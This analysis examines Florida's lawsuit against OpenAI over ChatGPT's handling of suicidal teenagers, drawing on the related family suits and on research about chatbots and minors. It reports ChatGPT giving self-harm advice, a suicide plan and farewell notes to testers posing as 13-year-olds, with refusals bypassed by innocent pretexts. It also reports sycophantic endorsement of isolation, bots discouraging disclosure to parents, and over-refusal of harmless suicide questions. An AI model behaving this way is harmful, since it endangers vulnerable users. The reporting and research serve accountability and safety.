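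The family has a stronger point about keeping the conversation going. In 2025 OpenAI changed its guidance from saying ChatGPT "should not" change or quit the conversation to saying it "should never" do so. In one of OpenAI's examples of an unacceptable reply, ChatGPT says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and mentions a crisis line. OpenAI's preferred reply gives similar referrals more warmly, which may be kinder to someone in distress. But "should never" rules out ending a conversation that has itself become dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm.

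The lawyers also say that the rushed launch produced contradictory rules, including one that forbade ChatGPT to ask users what they intended. In the 2024 version of the rules, OpenAI told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The 2025 version does forbid the model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but that rule is in a section on illicit behaviour.

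None of this shows how OpenAI trained the model Adam used. *Introducing the Model Spec* says OpenAI intended the document to guide researchers and trainers. The company had not yet used the 2024 version in that form, though parts came from earlier training documents. In 2025 it wrote that its models did not yet fully follow the rules. The family notes that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 by April. His crisis was deepening over the same months, so the increase does not show that the February revision changed ChatGPT's behaviour. The replies his parents quote also broke the 2025 rules, which prohibited enabling self-harm and "normalizing harmful behavior."

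OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics but said it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had presented the February revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom."

The 2025 Model Spec is also useful evidence of what OpenAI knew. Two months before Adam died, OpenAI wrote in it that a model could cause harm by doing what a user asked, and gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example. Florida does not quote this passage, though it is much closer to Adam's case than the 2023 warning about crime. OpenAI could answer that it had a rule against the danger and was not ignoring it. Florida would then need to show that OpenAI knew its models were breaking that rule.

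### Did OpenAI know that users were in danger?

The Raines' lawyers allege, on information and belief, that after May 2024 OpenAI's internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises and self-harm. Such reports could be the most important evidence in either case, but the lawyers quote none. They also say researchers, journalists and mental health professionals warned OpenAI about emotional dependency, without naming or dating any of the warnings.

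As evidence of what OpenAI knew about Adam himself, the family relies on the automatic scores for his messages. Its lawyers add that OpenAI was able to analyse whole conversations for patterns such as growing isolation, and that doing so "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. Their wording implies that OpenAI did not run this analysis on his chats. Their argument supports the claim that the company should have known he was in danger, but it does not show that anyone there knew.

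### Altman's personal role

Florida's evidence against Altman mostly concerns his honesty, and much of it comes from an article in The New Yorker. The state says that in December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that the board then learned the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly said that a new model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice. OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression." Two former board members, Helen Toner on a podcast and Tasha McCauley in court testimony, have accused Altman of dishonesty.

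These accounts make it easier to believe that he would cut a safety review short, but they describe events before GPT-4o, and none mentions suicide. Only paragraph 165 directly connects him to the testing dispute. The state does not name the staff he allegedly overruled, nor do the Raines' lawyers, who use almost the same sentence. Emails from that spring, or testimony about it, could settle whether it happened. The state would also have to show what the staff had warned him about. If they only asked for more time to test for catastrophic risks, he would not have learned from that request that suicidal users were in danger. Whether he would be personally liable is a separate legal question.

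The state also uses the TED interview, which Altman gave on the day Adam died. The state claims, in its own words, that he preferred releasing AI systems to "using safety guardrails." The family's lawyers quote more of his answer, in which he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low." He did not reject guardrails in either version. A jury could take the remark as indifference, or as a sign that he did not know how ChatGPT was answering people like Adam.

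## What evidence does the complaint offer on self-harm among minors?

The Florida Attorney General describes only one minor's suicide, Adam Raine's, so the state's wider claim that ChatGPT endangers children rests on research and on OpenAI's alleged failure to provide protections. The research, in paragraphs 69 to 86 of the complaint, consists mainly of tests in which adults posed as teenagers, surveys of teenagers and a study of Reddit posts.

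Only two of the research teams tested how ChatGPT answers a teenager. Much of the other evidence concerns companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which let users talk to an invented friend, partner or therapist. None of the studies followed teenagers over time to see whether chatbots made them more likely to harm themselves.

### Tests in which adults posed as teenagers

The strongest evidence in these paragraphs is *Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of online platforms. Its researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts and gave each user's age as 13. The invented users were a depressed and suicidal girl, a child fixated on losing weight and a child interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 questions for each child and talked to GPT-4o for up to two hours, following up some of its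 suggestions. Using the girl's account, they obtained advice on self-injury within two minutes, a suicide plan after 65 minutes and farewell notes after 72. When ChatGPT refused to answer a question, they could easily get an answer by giving an innocent reason for asking.

They also sent each of the 60 questions 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that outside developers use. They classed 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, meaning the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The rate was lowest for suicide and self-harm, at 176 of 400 (44%).

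Florida quotes neither percentage, although 44% is more useful than any figure it does quote about ChatGPT and self-harm. However, the 44% does not describe conversations with a 13-year-old, because the API runs did not use the children's accounts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a research review by staff of the helpline Crisis Text Line, mistakenly attaches it to the suicidal girl's profile. The percentage also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, since these ranged from direct requests about lethal methods to a general question about wound healing.

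The risk may have been higher in the app, where the researchers got harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions. Through the API, only 36 questions produced at least one harmful reply in 20 attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that ChatGPT's standing instructions in the app may make it more compliant. Its researchers could also press ChatGPT for an answer in the app.

In paragraph 78, the state says a typical conversation began with a "cursory warning" and went on to detailed plans. That description follows an Associated Press story, whose reporters reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and wrote of "warnings" without calling them cursory. PBS carried the story as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, which reports that ChatGPT also often gave a crisis hotline. OpenAI replied that it was still working on ChatGPT's responses.

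The state then quotes the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying "there are no guardrails." He was describing his first reaction, and went on to call the guardrails "barely there." His researchers classed 224 of the 400 replies on suicide and self-harm as not harmful. That is a poor safety record, but a model with no safeguards would probably have done worse.

The second test is from *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), in which Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, describes playing three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, companion apps and therapy apps. Each teenager asked the bot to endorse two bad ideas. One of them, a depressed 15-year-old girl, wanted to spend a month in her room without human contact and to join her AI friends "in eternity," which Clark intended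 as a euphemism for suicide.

The state reports in paragraph 77 that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported the second idea 30% of the time. Clark put each idea to each bot in a single conversation, so 30% means that three of the ten products endorsed it, including the companion apps Nomi and Replika. ChatGPT, which Clark had told to act as a therapist, endorsed only one of the six ideas.

Clark does not report which idea ChatGPT endorsed, but his totals narrow it down. Nine bots approved of the month in the girl's room, and six bots approved of only one idea each, so at least five of those six approved of the month. ChatGPT's one endorsement was therefore probably of the month in her room. That would still be a serious failure, since the girl had stopped her treatment and cut off her friends and family. But the 30% figure is weak evidence that ChatGPT supports a teenager's wish to die.

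Florida also leaves out two of Clark's observations. He was not sure that the three bots had understood the euphemism, and he found all ten "exceptionally clear and emphatic" when a teenager explicitly raised self-harm. His study was a small pilot with conversations of 15 to 30 minutes, far shorter than the months of contact the families describe.

### Evidence from companion apps

Paragraph 80 begins with ChatGPT's sycophancy and gives a role-play as an example. A researcher posing as a teenage girl said she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods, and the bot replied that the trip sounded like fun. But the article the state cites, Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (2025), describes the bot as an AI companion designed for personal conversation.

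The role-play appears to come from tests that Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan's lab ran with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children. According to Futurism, those tests focused on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* says that the apps sometimes suggested that users harm themselves. This finding does not show how ChatGPT would have answered.

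In paragraph 86, the state says Common Sense Media advises people under 18 not to use "ChatGPT and other AI" for companionship. That advice is also based on the nonprofit's tests of companion apps. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) applies the advice to "AI companions" and does not single out ChatGPT. Its survey counted ChatGPT as a companion when a teenager used it as one, so the state's reading is defensible. That reading should not suggest, however, that the nonprofit reached its advice by testing ChatGPT.

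Florida stretches a Drexel University study further, claiming in paragraph 70 that it suggests teenagers are becoming unhealthily attached to "AI such as ChatGPT." *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts, all from Reddit's forum for Character.AI. Even the press release that the state cites (Drexel University, 2026) gives Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples. The study's only connection to OpenAI is that the researchers used one of its models to pick out posts that seemed to be by teenagers, then checked the results by hand.

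The state correctly reports that the posts contained all six signs in a standard model of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. But Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words about addiction, dependence and attachment. Their study therefore describes what overuse is like for teenagers who complain of it, but not how many have the problem. The consequences they emphasise are lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships, not self-harm.

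A larger follow-up, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), appeared in September 2026, three months after Florida sued. It analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion bots. Users described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse relationships, as well as dependence and disruption to their lives. Knowing the bot was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. If the same is true of ChatGPT, a notice reminding teenagers that it is not a person would not be enough to protect them.

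Findings about companion apps are somewhat relevant to ChatGPT, which also remembers users and expresses sympathy. But Zuromski and colleagues found that companion apps tend to handle simulated adolescent crises worse than general-purpose chatbots do, and to refer users to help less often. So the state cannot simply apply the companion apps' failure rates to ChatGPT.

### What teenagers report

The surveys asked real teenagers about their own experiences. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The state correctly reports that 72% had tried an AI companion and that a third used one for social interaction or relationships. That third includes teenagers who used companions to practise conversation or role-play, and only 12% of those surveyed used them for emotional or mental health support.

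In paragraph 76 the state adds that 33% of "adolescent users" had discussed something serious with AI instead of a person, and that 24% had shared private information. Both percentages are shares of the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions, and about half of those who reported either behavior had done it only once or twice. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with models such as ChatGPT. If they had, the 72% figure is too high. The survey reported no findings on self-harm.

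The survey that did ask about self-harm, by Florida Atlantic University and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire, covered 3,466 teenagers nationwide, about 60% of whom had used a conversational chatbot. In paragraph 82, the state says that 13% of users were "exposed to suicidal messages" and 15% were encouraged towards risky behaviour or self-harm. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* uses stronger wording, reporting that between 13% and 19% said chatbots had encouraged harmful acts, including self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Thirteen per cent of the users would be about 270 teenagers.

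The published summaries do not break these figures down by product. The state refers to "AI chatbots like ChatGPT," but the university's release does not name ChatGPT, and *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) calls the bots in the survey AI companions. The survey relied on teenagers' memories, so a frightening reply to a sincere message may have counted the same as a dark line in a role-play. Boys and 13-year-olds reported more of these experiences than others did. The figures also do not show whether any of these teenagers later hurt themselves.

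*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a 2026 study led by Anne Maheux, recorded what young people typed, which avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. It found that requests for help with distress were relatively infrequent, but its sample was not representative and it did not measure outcomes. Florida quotes Maheux in paragraph 84 on a different point, her warning that agreeable chatbots could distort what young people expect from friends and parents.

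| Research the state cites | What the researchers studied | Was ChatGPT included? | Finding on suicide or self-harm | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Three fake accounts and 1,200 API replies | Yes, running on GPT-4o | 44% of 400 replies were harmful | Answers |
| Clark | Ten bots, six bad ideas each | Yes, one of the ten | Three bots endorsed a euphemism for suicide | Answers |
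| Stanford University | Role-play with companion apps | Apparently not | None in the exchange the state quotes | Answers |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | 318 posts about Character.AI | No | None that the state cites | Dependence, as teenagers described it |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 teenagers | Only when used as a companion | None | Use and attitudes |
| Florida Atlantic University | 3,466 teenagers | Not broken down by product | 13% of users saw suicidal messages, according to the state | Teenagers' reports of what bots wrote |

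In paragraph 83 the state asserts that "every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result," namely that ChatGPT befriends vulnerable teenagers and then betrays them. It cites only *Fake Friend* for this. Clark's results for ChatGPT contradict such a sweeping claim. Zuromski and colleagues found that most chatbots offered crisis resources when testers imitated the way adolescents talk about suicide, and that newer models responded much better than older ones to direct statements.

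The reviewers also identified a weakness that would support a narrower version of Florida's argument. Chatbots often miss indirect hints of suicidal thoughts, especially when a user scatters them across several messages, and teenagers often disclose such thoughts this way. They found no study that tracked how talking to a chatbot affects young people's suicide risk over time. Research therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT has given dangerous answers to people posing as children, but does not yet show whether chatbots raise or lower the rate of self-harm among children.

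### Did OpenAI mislead parents?

The complaint's first numbered paragraph reads only "Not so," with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page for parents. In paragraph 48, the state alleges that OpenAI "specifically targets families with its safety messaging." The paragraph includes a LinkedIn post that, judging by its web address, claimed ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." In paragraph 49, the state also alleges that OpenAI promoted some of ChatGPT's functions as wholesome tools for children.

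To prove that such a statement was false, Florida has to compare it with what ChatGPT was doing when parents read it. The state doesn't give the post's publication date, only the date its lawyers last viewed it, 1 June 2026. Both of the state's tests of ChatGPT were published in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls. They are good evidence against any safety claim OpenAI made that summer, but much weaker evidence against a claim made in 2026, when the company was offering teenagers a different version. Repeating the tests on a teenager's account in 2026 would be much more useful.

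*Fake Friend* contains better evidence of deception than the state uses in these paragraphs. OpenAI's terms said that users under 18 needed a parent's permission, but the researchers signed up as 13-year-olds without providing any proof of permission. OpenAI's usage policies banned using ChatGPT to promote suicide or self-harm and said that the company might act against accounts that broke the rules. OpenAI took no action against the test accounts, even though ChatGPT sometimes flagged a question as a possible violation. A parent who read those rules could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI enforced them.

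### The missing safeguards

In paragraphs 73 to 75, Florida objects that OpenAI does not verify ages, makes account linking optional, gives parents no access to chats, and sends alerts only in "limited situations." The measures OpenAI listed in its reply to the lawsuit address some of these objections better than others.

The state exaggerates the lack of age checks when it says the free version has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever." The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that people signing up for a free account had to enter a date of birth, though OpenAI did not check whether it was true. The center registered its test accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT still produced the suicide plan and the notes, which shows that knowing a user's age is not enough to prevent such responses.

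Age prediction helps only if ChatGPT behaves differently with users the system classes as minors. OpenAI's more protective version is meant to do that, including for teenagers who lie about their age or whose parents don't know about the account. The system can still mistake a child for an adult, and reducing that error means treating more adults as children. The state cites no test of how accurately the system predicts age or how the protective version responds to a suicidal teenager.

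On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls that would let parents link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over by email invitation and turn off features such as memory. The system would also notify parents if it detected that their child was in acute distress. Florida's main objection is that these alerts reach too few families, although paragraph 75 of its complaint begins by alleging that ChatGPT "lacks basic controls" for notifying parents.

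That objection is strong. The Washington Times (2026), citing a RAND Corporation survey, reported that most young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support tell no one. A parent who does not know about the conversations has little reason to set up alerts for them. Optional linking is therefore likely to miss many of the teenagers who most need it, including any who refuse an invitation because they have something to hide.

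There is little independent evidence on how well the alerts work when accounts are linked. In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues wrote that research on detecting suicide risk during live conversations in consumer chatbots was "virtually nonexistent." They also noted that companies largely choose the measures by which the public judges their products. The most useful figures would be how many alerts OpenAI sends, how many concern a child in real danger, and how many crises the system misses. Florida cites none of these figures, though it could ask OpenAI for them in the lawsuit.

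### The case against stricter controls

Stricter controls could deter teenagers who would not ask a parent for help. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report on a RAND survey of people aged 12 to 21, some of them adults, about using chatbots for mental health advice. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reported that 19.2% had sought such advice, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost 92% of those who had sought advice found it helpful.

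That last figure needs caution because, according to AJMC, it may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users tell them. A teenager can find a reply comforting and still be worse off for it. But the numbers show that many young people would lose something they value if their parents could read every conversation. In the Common Sense survey, 12% of companion users said they could tell a chatbot things they would not tell friends or family. *Youth perspectives survey 2025*, from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, similarly says that children who tell nobody about online harms because of fear or shame may increasingly turn to chatbots.

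Privacy matters most for subjects that a teenager may have good reason to keep from a parent, such as sexuality or abuse at home. Giving parents full access to transcripts would expose those conversations as well as the dangerous ones. It could also drive some teenagers to companion apps, which, on the available evidence, handle crises worse than ChatGPT does.

A complete ban would raise the same problem. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling patients and families on using AI chatbots* tells doctors that advising families to avoid all chatbots is probably unrealistic and not the most helpful message, partly because search engines, social media and games now include them. That advice weighs against the state's later request to bar minors from ChatGPT.

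More cautious answers also have drawbacks. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots refused harmless questions about suicide, and another study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention advice. None of the adults interviewed about using chatbots during a crisis had called a crisis line the chatbot recommended, and some had found the referral distressing. A company could pass a simple safety test with a chatbot that gives a phone number and ends the conversation, without helping the person.

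These objections are much stronger against letting parents read everything than against warning them of an emergency, because an alert need not reveal months of conversation. Clark, who is critical of AI therapy for teenagers, recommends notifying parents of "signs of imminent risk" and requiring their consent before therapy begins. Even a brief alert could make things worse if the parent is the source of the danger. Zuromski and colleagues found that researchers had not adequately studied how a chatbot could recognise a child in that situation, so a system that contacts parents by default would need an alternative, such as another trusted adult or a trained reviewer.

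## How does the state's suit relate to the families' wrongful-death suits?

Families had been suing OpenAI over suicides for nine months when Florida filed its case, and all four suicides in the state's complaint also appear in private lawsuits. Florida drew heavily on those suits but seeks different remedies under different laws. Unlike a family suing for wrongful death, the state could win some of its claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

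### The private suits

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in October 2024, against the chatbot company Character.AI, according to the petition they later filed in the San Francisco Superior Court proceeding. The Raines filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

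On 6 November 2025 the same two organisations filed seven more suits in California, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over psychological harm. Their lawyers say that Madden and Irwin had suicidal thoughts.

The estate of Suzanne Adams, Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, filed suit in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, shortly after Florida sued, a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

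| Filed | Who is suing | Who died | Age | In Florida's complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine | Their son Adam | 16 | Yes, citing the lawsuit |
| 6 November 2025 | Cedric Lacey | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | No |
| 6 November 2025 | Kirk and Alicia Shamblin | Their son Zane | 23 | Yes, citing CNN |
| 6 November 2025 | Karen Enneking | Her son Joshua | 26 | Yes, citing the lawsuit |
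| 6 November 2025 | Jennifer "Kate" Fox | Her husband, Joe Ceccanti | 48 | No |
| 11 December 2025 | First County Bank, for Adams's estate | Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself | 83 | Yes, citing no source |
| June 2026 | A Canadian mother | Her daughter | Not reported | No, filed too late |

The list is incomplete, and some later cases concern people who survived. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In mid-October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analysed five more private complaints, including a proposed class action.

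NPR reported more than 20 private suits when Florida sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported "dozens" by October. Neither total is limited to suicides, so the number of pending suits over a suicide is uncertain. It is at least seven if all the suits in the table are still pending.

### Coordination in San Francisco

California has put 12 of the cases before one judge, currently Ethan Schulman. Eight, including the Raines', were in the original petition. The four that joined before the hearing are the Adams estate's case and three that the court's order lists without describing, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. The Tech Justice Law Project says the 12 came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. The lawyers had also asked the court to coordinate similar future cases and said they were investigating dozens of other potential claims,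 so the group has probably grown.

Coordination does not merge the lawsuits, so each family must still prove its own case. The lawyers acknowledged in their petition that the cases need not go to trial together, but argued that coordination would avoid a great deal of repeated work. For the eight original cases, they expected to take sworn testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records.

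The arrangement covers only cases in California's state courts, so Schulman has no authority over Florida's suit in Highlands County or over private suits in federal court about the Florida State University shooting.

### How far Florida relies on the families

The Florida Attorney General's Office cites the Raines' lawsuit in four footnotes and Karen Enneking's in one, and relies on CNN for its account of Zane Shamblin. It also cites private lawsuits outside the suicide cases. For example, its account of the university shooting cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow, even though state prosecutors had read the gunman's chat logs themselves.

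FDUTPA requires the attorney general's office to investigate before it sues, and the office asserts in paragraph 9 of its complaint that it did. But for the suicides, it cites no interviews with relatives and no records it obtained itself. Its footnotes cite the Raines' original complaint, which the family had amended in October 2025, so the state missed the newer allegations about OpenAI's written rules on self-harm, which had been public for seven months when it sued.

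Florida may rely on other plaintiffs' allegations in its complaint, but at trial those allegations are not evidence that the events happened. Florida would need the conversations themselves, from OpenAI or the families, and witnesses who could explain them. If the full transcripts undercut a family's account, they would also undercut Florida's.

### The deaths Florida left out

The state's complaint does not mention Amaurie Lacey or Joe Ceccanti. The state could easily have found both cases, because their relatives sued on the same day as the Enneking and Shamblin families, and the same two organisations represent the plaintiffs in all four cases.

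Lacey is the more surprising omission. According to Fortune's account of the lawsuit, he was 17 and began using ChatGPT for help. In paragraph 77 the state alleges "several instances" in which AI, including ChatGPT, encouraged adolescents to harm themselves or others, but the only minor's suicide it describes is Adam Raine's. The families' lawyers identified two minors among their eight cases. Including Lacey would have given the state a second named child and made Raine's case harder to dismiss as an exception.

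The fraud count depends on harm to Florida minors, and the lawyers' summary does not place him in Florida, so his case might not have fixed that count. Including it would also have added another set of untested allegations.

Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin were all 26 or younger, and the state often explains the danger by pointing to the immaturity of young users. Including the suicide of Ceccanti, who was 48 and married, would have suggested that the alleged defect does not depend on youth. The petition's boilerplate reference to delusional disorder would not by itself have connected his death to the state's accounts of delusion.

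The state used three of the five suicides in the petition and has not explained the choice. It may have judged that the other two would add little to a case about deception, or it may have chosen the stories with the most press coverage. Because it left two out, it cannot present its examples as a full account of the deaths that families blame on ChatGPT.

### What each side must prove, and what it can win

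The families are seeking compensation for their own loss through wrongful-death claims. They are also suing as "successors-in-interest," which allows them to pursue claims that the dead person could have brought. The state is suing on behalf of the public, under FDUTPA and common law.

| | Families' suits | Florida's FDUTPA counts | Florida's other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Close relatives or the estate | The attorney general's office | The same office, claiming a power to sue in the public interest |
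| What the plaintiff must prove about a particular death | That OpenAI's product or conduct was a legal cause of it | Nothing, if other evidence shows an unfair or deceptive practice | That OpenAI caused it, if the state wants damages for it |
| Who receives the money | The relatives and the estate | The state receives penalties; consumers may receive compensation | The complaint seeks damages for the state and its citizens without dividing them |
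| What a court can order | Damages, and safeguards if the family proves grounds for an order | Penalties, repayment, and an end to the unlawful practices | Damages, and an end to the public nuisance |

The families also use consumer-protection law, since all eight suits in the original petition include a claim for unfair business practices. California lets private plaintiffs seek repayment and court orders through such a claim, but only public lawyers can collect civil penalties.

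A victory for Florida would not automatically bring the Raines or the Shamblins any money. Any penalties would go to the state, and Keller Postman (2026), the private firm working on the case, says Florida is seeking damages "on behalf of the people of Florida." Karen Enneking has a better argument for a share because her son lived in Florida, but the complaint does not set up a fund for bereaved families.

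The families' more specific demands could also change ChatGPT more directly. The Raines allege that OpenAI already has the technology to end conversations about self-harm, because it blocks users who seek copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The general order that Florida requests might never require OpenAI to end those conversations. But an order that Florida wins would protect everyone in the state, while a family that settles for money may end its case without changing ChatGPT.

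### Why Florida pleads no wrongful-death count

Under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, the representative of the dead person's estate sues on behalf of the surviving relatives, so the claim does not belong to the state. The attorney general does not represent Joshua Enneking's estate, and Enneking's mother has already sued. Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin lived and died in other states.

FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Florida has to present its four FDUTPA counts as claims about how OpenAI designed, described and sold ChatGPT. The suicides serve as evidence of how dangerous the product was and of what OpenAI failed to tell its customers.

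The state may not need to prove what caused a suicide. To prove deception, it has to show that OpenAI was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. Suppose OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while the chatbot was still giving dangerous answers to users registered as 13. A parent who paid for a subscription because of that assurance could have been misled even if their child was unharmed. Adam Raine's death would help show why the missing information mattered, but jurors would not have to agree on why he died.

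Unfairness is harder to separate from the deaths. Under the test in paragraph 183, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. The state could rely on other injuries, such as bad medical advice, but the suicides are among the most serious harms it describes. If it uses them to show substantial injury, OpenAI can dispute what caused each one and point to ChatGPT's benefits for other users.

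Florida must prove causation to win its negligence and strict product liability counts, where it pleads proximate cause. The state also makes a direct causal claim in paragraph 92, writing that Raine "isn't the only person who might still be alive" without ChatGPT. It could lose on that claim and still win on deception. Such a verdict would establish that OpenAI misled consumers but would not settle whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death, the central question in his family's suit.

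### Keller Postman's role

Florida has hired Keller Postman, a private firm that specialises in mass litigation. The firm cites its earlier work for Texas, which obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over biometric privacy. Three of its lawyers are listed in the signature block of Florida's complaint, two of them from Chicago and awaiting permission to appear in a Florida court.

Keller Postman's announcement of the lawsuit is mostly about deception, data collection and parents' lack of control. It mentions self-harm once and does not name anyone who died. None of the eight suits in the families' petition lists the firm as counsel, so those families have no say through their own lawyers in how it presents their relatives' deaths.

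Keller Postman did not disclose how Florida is paying it. In other cases, Uthmeier has hired firms that accept reduced rates or a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the state recovers. Cooper & Kirk took Florida's case against Snapchat on contingency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG*.

Florida law caps contingency fees for the state's outside lawyers at $50 million, but the cap may not always apply. Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, argued that it did not cover more than $70 million in fees from opioid settlements because the money came from the companies she had sued. Legal Newsline's *Private lawyers pocket $73 million in Florida's opioid case* reported that a legal reform group disagreed.

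Contingency fees let states take on companies they could not otherwise afford to sue. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, made that case for his own small office in Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. But a firm on contingency earns more from a large payment than from a careful order about how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users. If Keller Postman has such a contract, Uthmeier's office would have to make sure that a settlement did not sacrifice such an order for a larger payment.

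Private law firms often represent both states and families. Edelson PC, which represents the Raines, has also helped Minnesota and Utah with cases against TikTok and typically charges states 20% of what they recover, according to the same article.

### How one set of cases could affect the other

The courts in San Francisco and Highlands County would not have to follow each other's rulings. But judges do read each other's decisions, and the families' lawyers noted in their petition that appellate courts had decided very little about harm from chatbots. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional product-liability theories to a new technology. The first careful ruling on whether those theories fit could therefore influence courts in other states. Within California, the order sends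 appeals from the coordinated cases to a single court, the First Appellate District, whose decisions could settle a disputed point for all the families.

The private case over the university shooting may matter sooner for Florida. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A decision on that duty could help or hurt the state's negligence counts. It would apply less directly to the suicides, because Enneking and Shamblin explicitly told ChatGPT about their own plans.

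Evidence is probably the most important connection between the cases. If the families obtain OpenAI's test results or its employees' testimony, and that material becomes public, Florida can use it to identify documents and witnesses to demand. The families could likewise benefit from what the state uncovers about OpenAI's policies on suicidal users. Confidentiality orders could slow this exchange, and the families' lawyers expected those orders to be complex.

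A jury verdict for the Raines would put pressure on OpenAI to settle with Florida, though it would not prove the state's case. A verdict for OpenAI would weaken Florida's best-known example but would not defeat the deception claims, because those concern what the company told consumers.

Florida and the families, including the Raines, can each settle only their own claims. Florida could still obtain some of what the families want from their wrongful-death suits by making changes to ChatGPT a condition of settlement. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta accepted conditions of this kind in August 2026, when it agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A family's private settlement could hinder Florida if its terms kept transcripts or testimony out of public view.

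### Later suits by other states

Eight more states announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own state courts under its consumer-protection law, as Florida had. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states had coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and that the suits shared long identical passages.

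The lawyers are probably from Kibler Fowler & Cave. In *Retention of Special Counsel*, the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked permission to hire that firm for a possible case against OpenAI and recommended a contingency fee.

Suicide is prominent in at least some of these cases. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves. According to Levy, Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities. The Raines say something similar happened to Adam.

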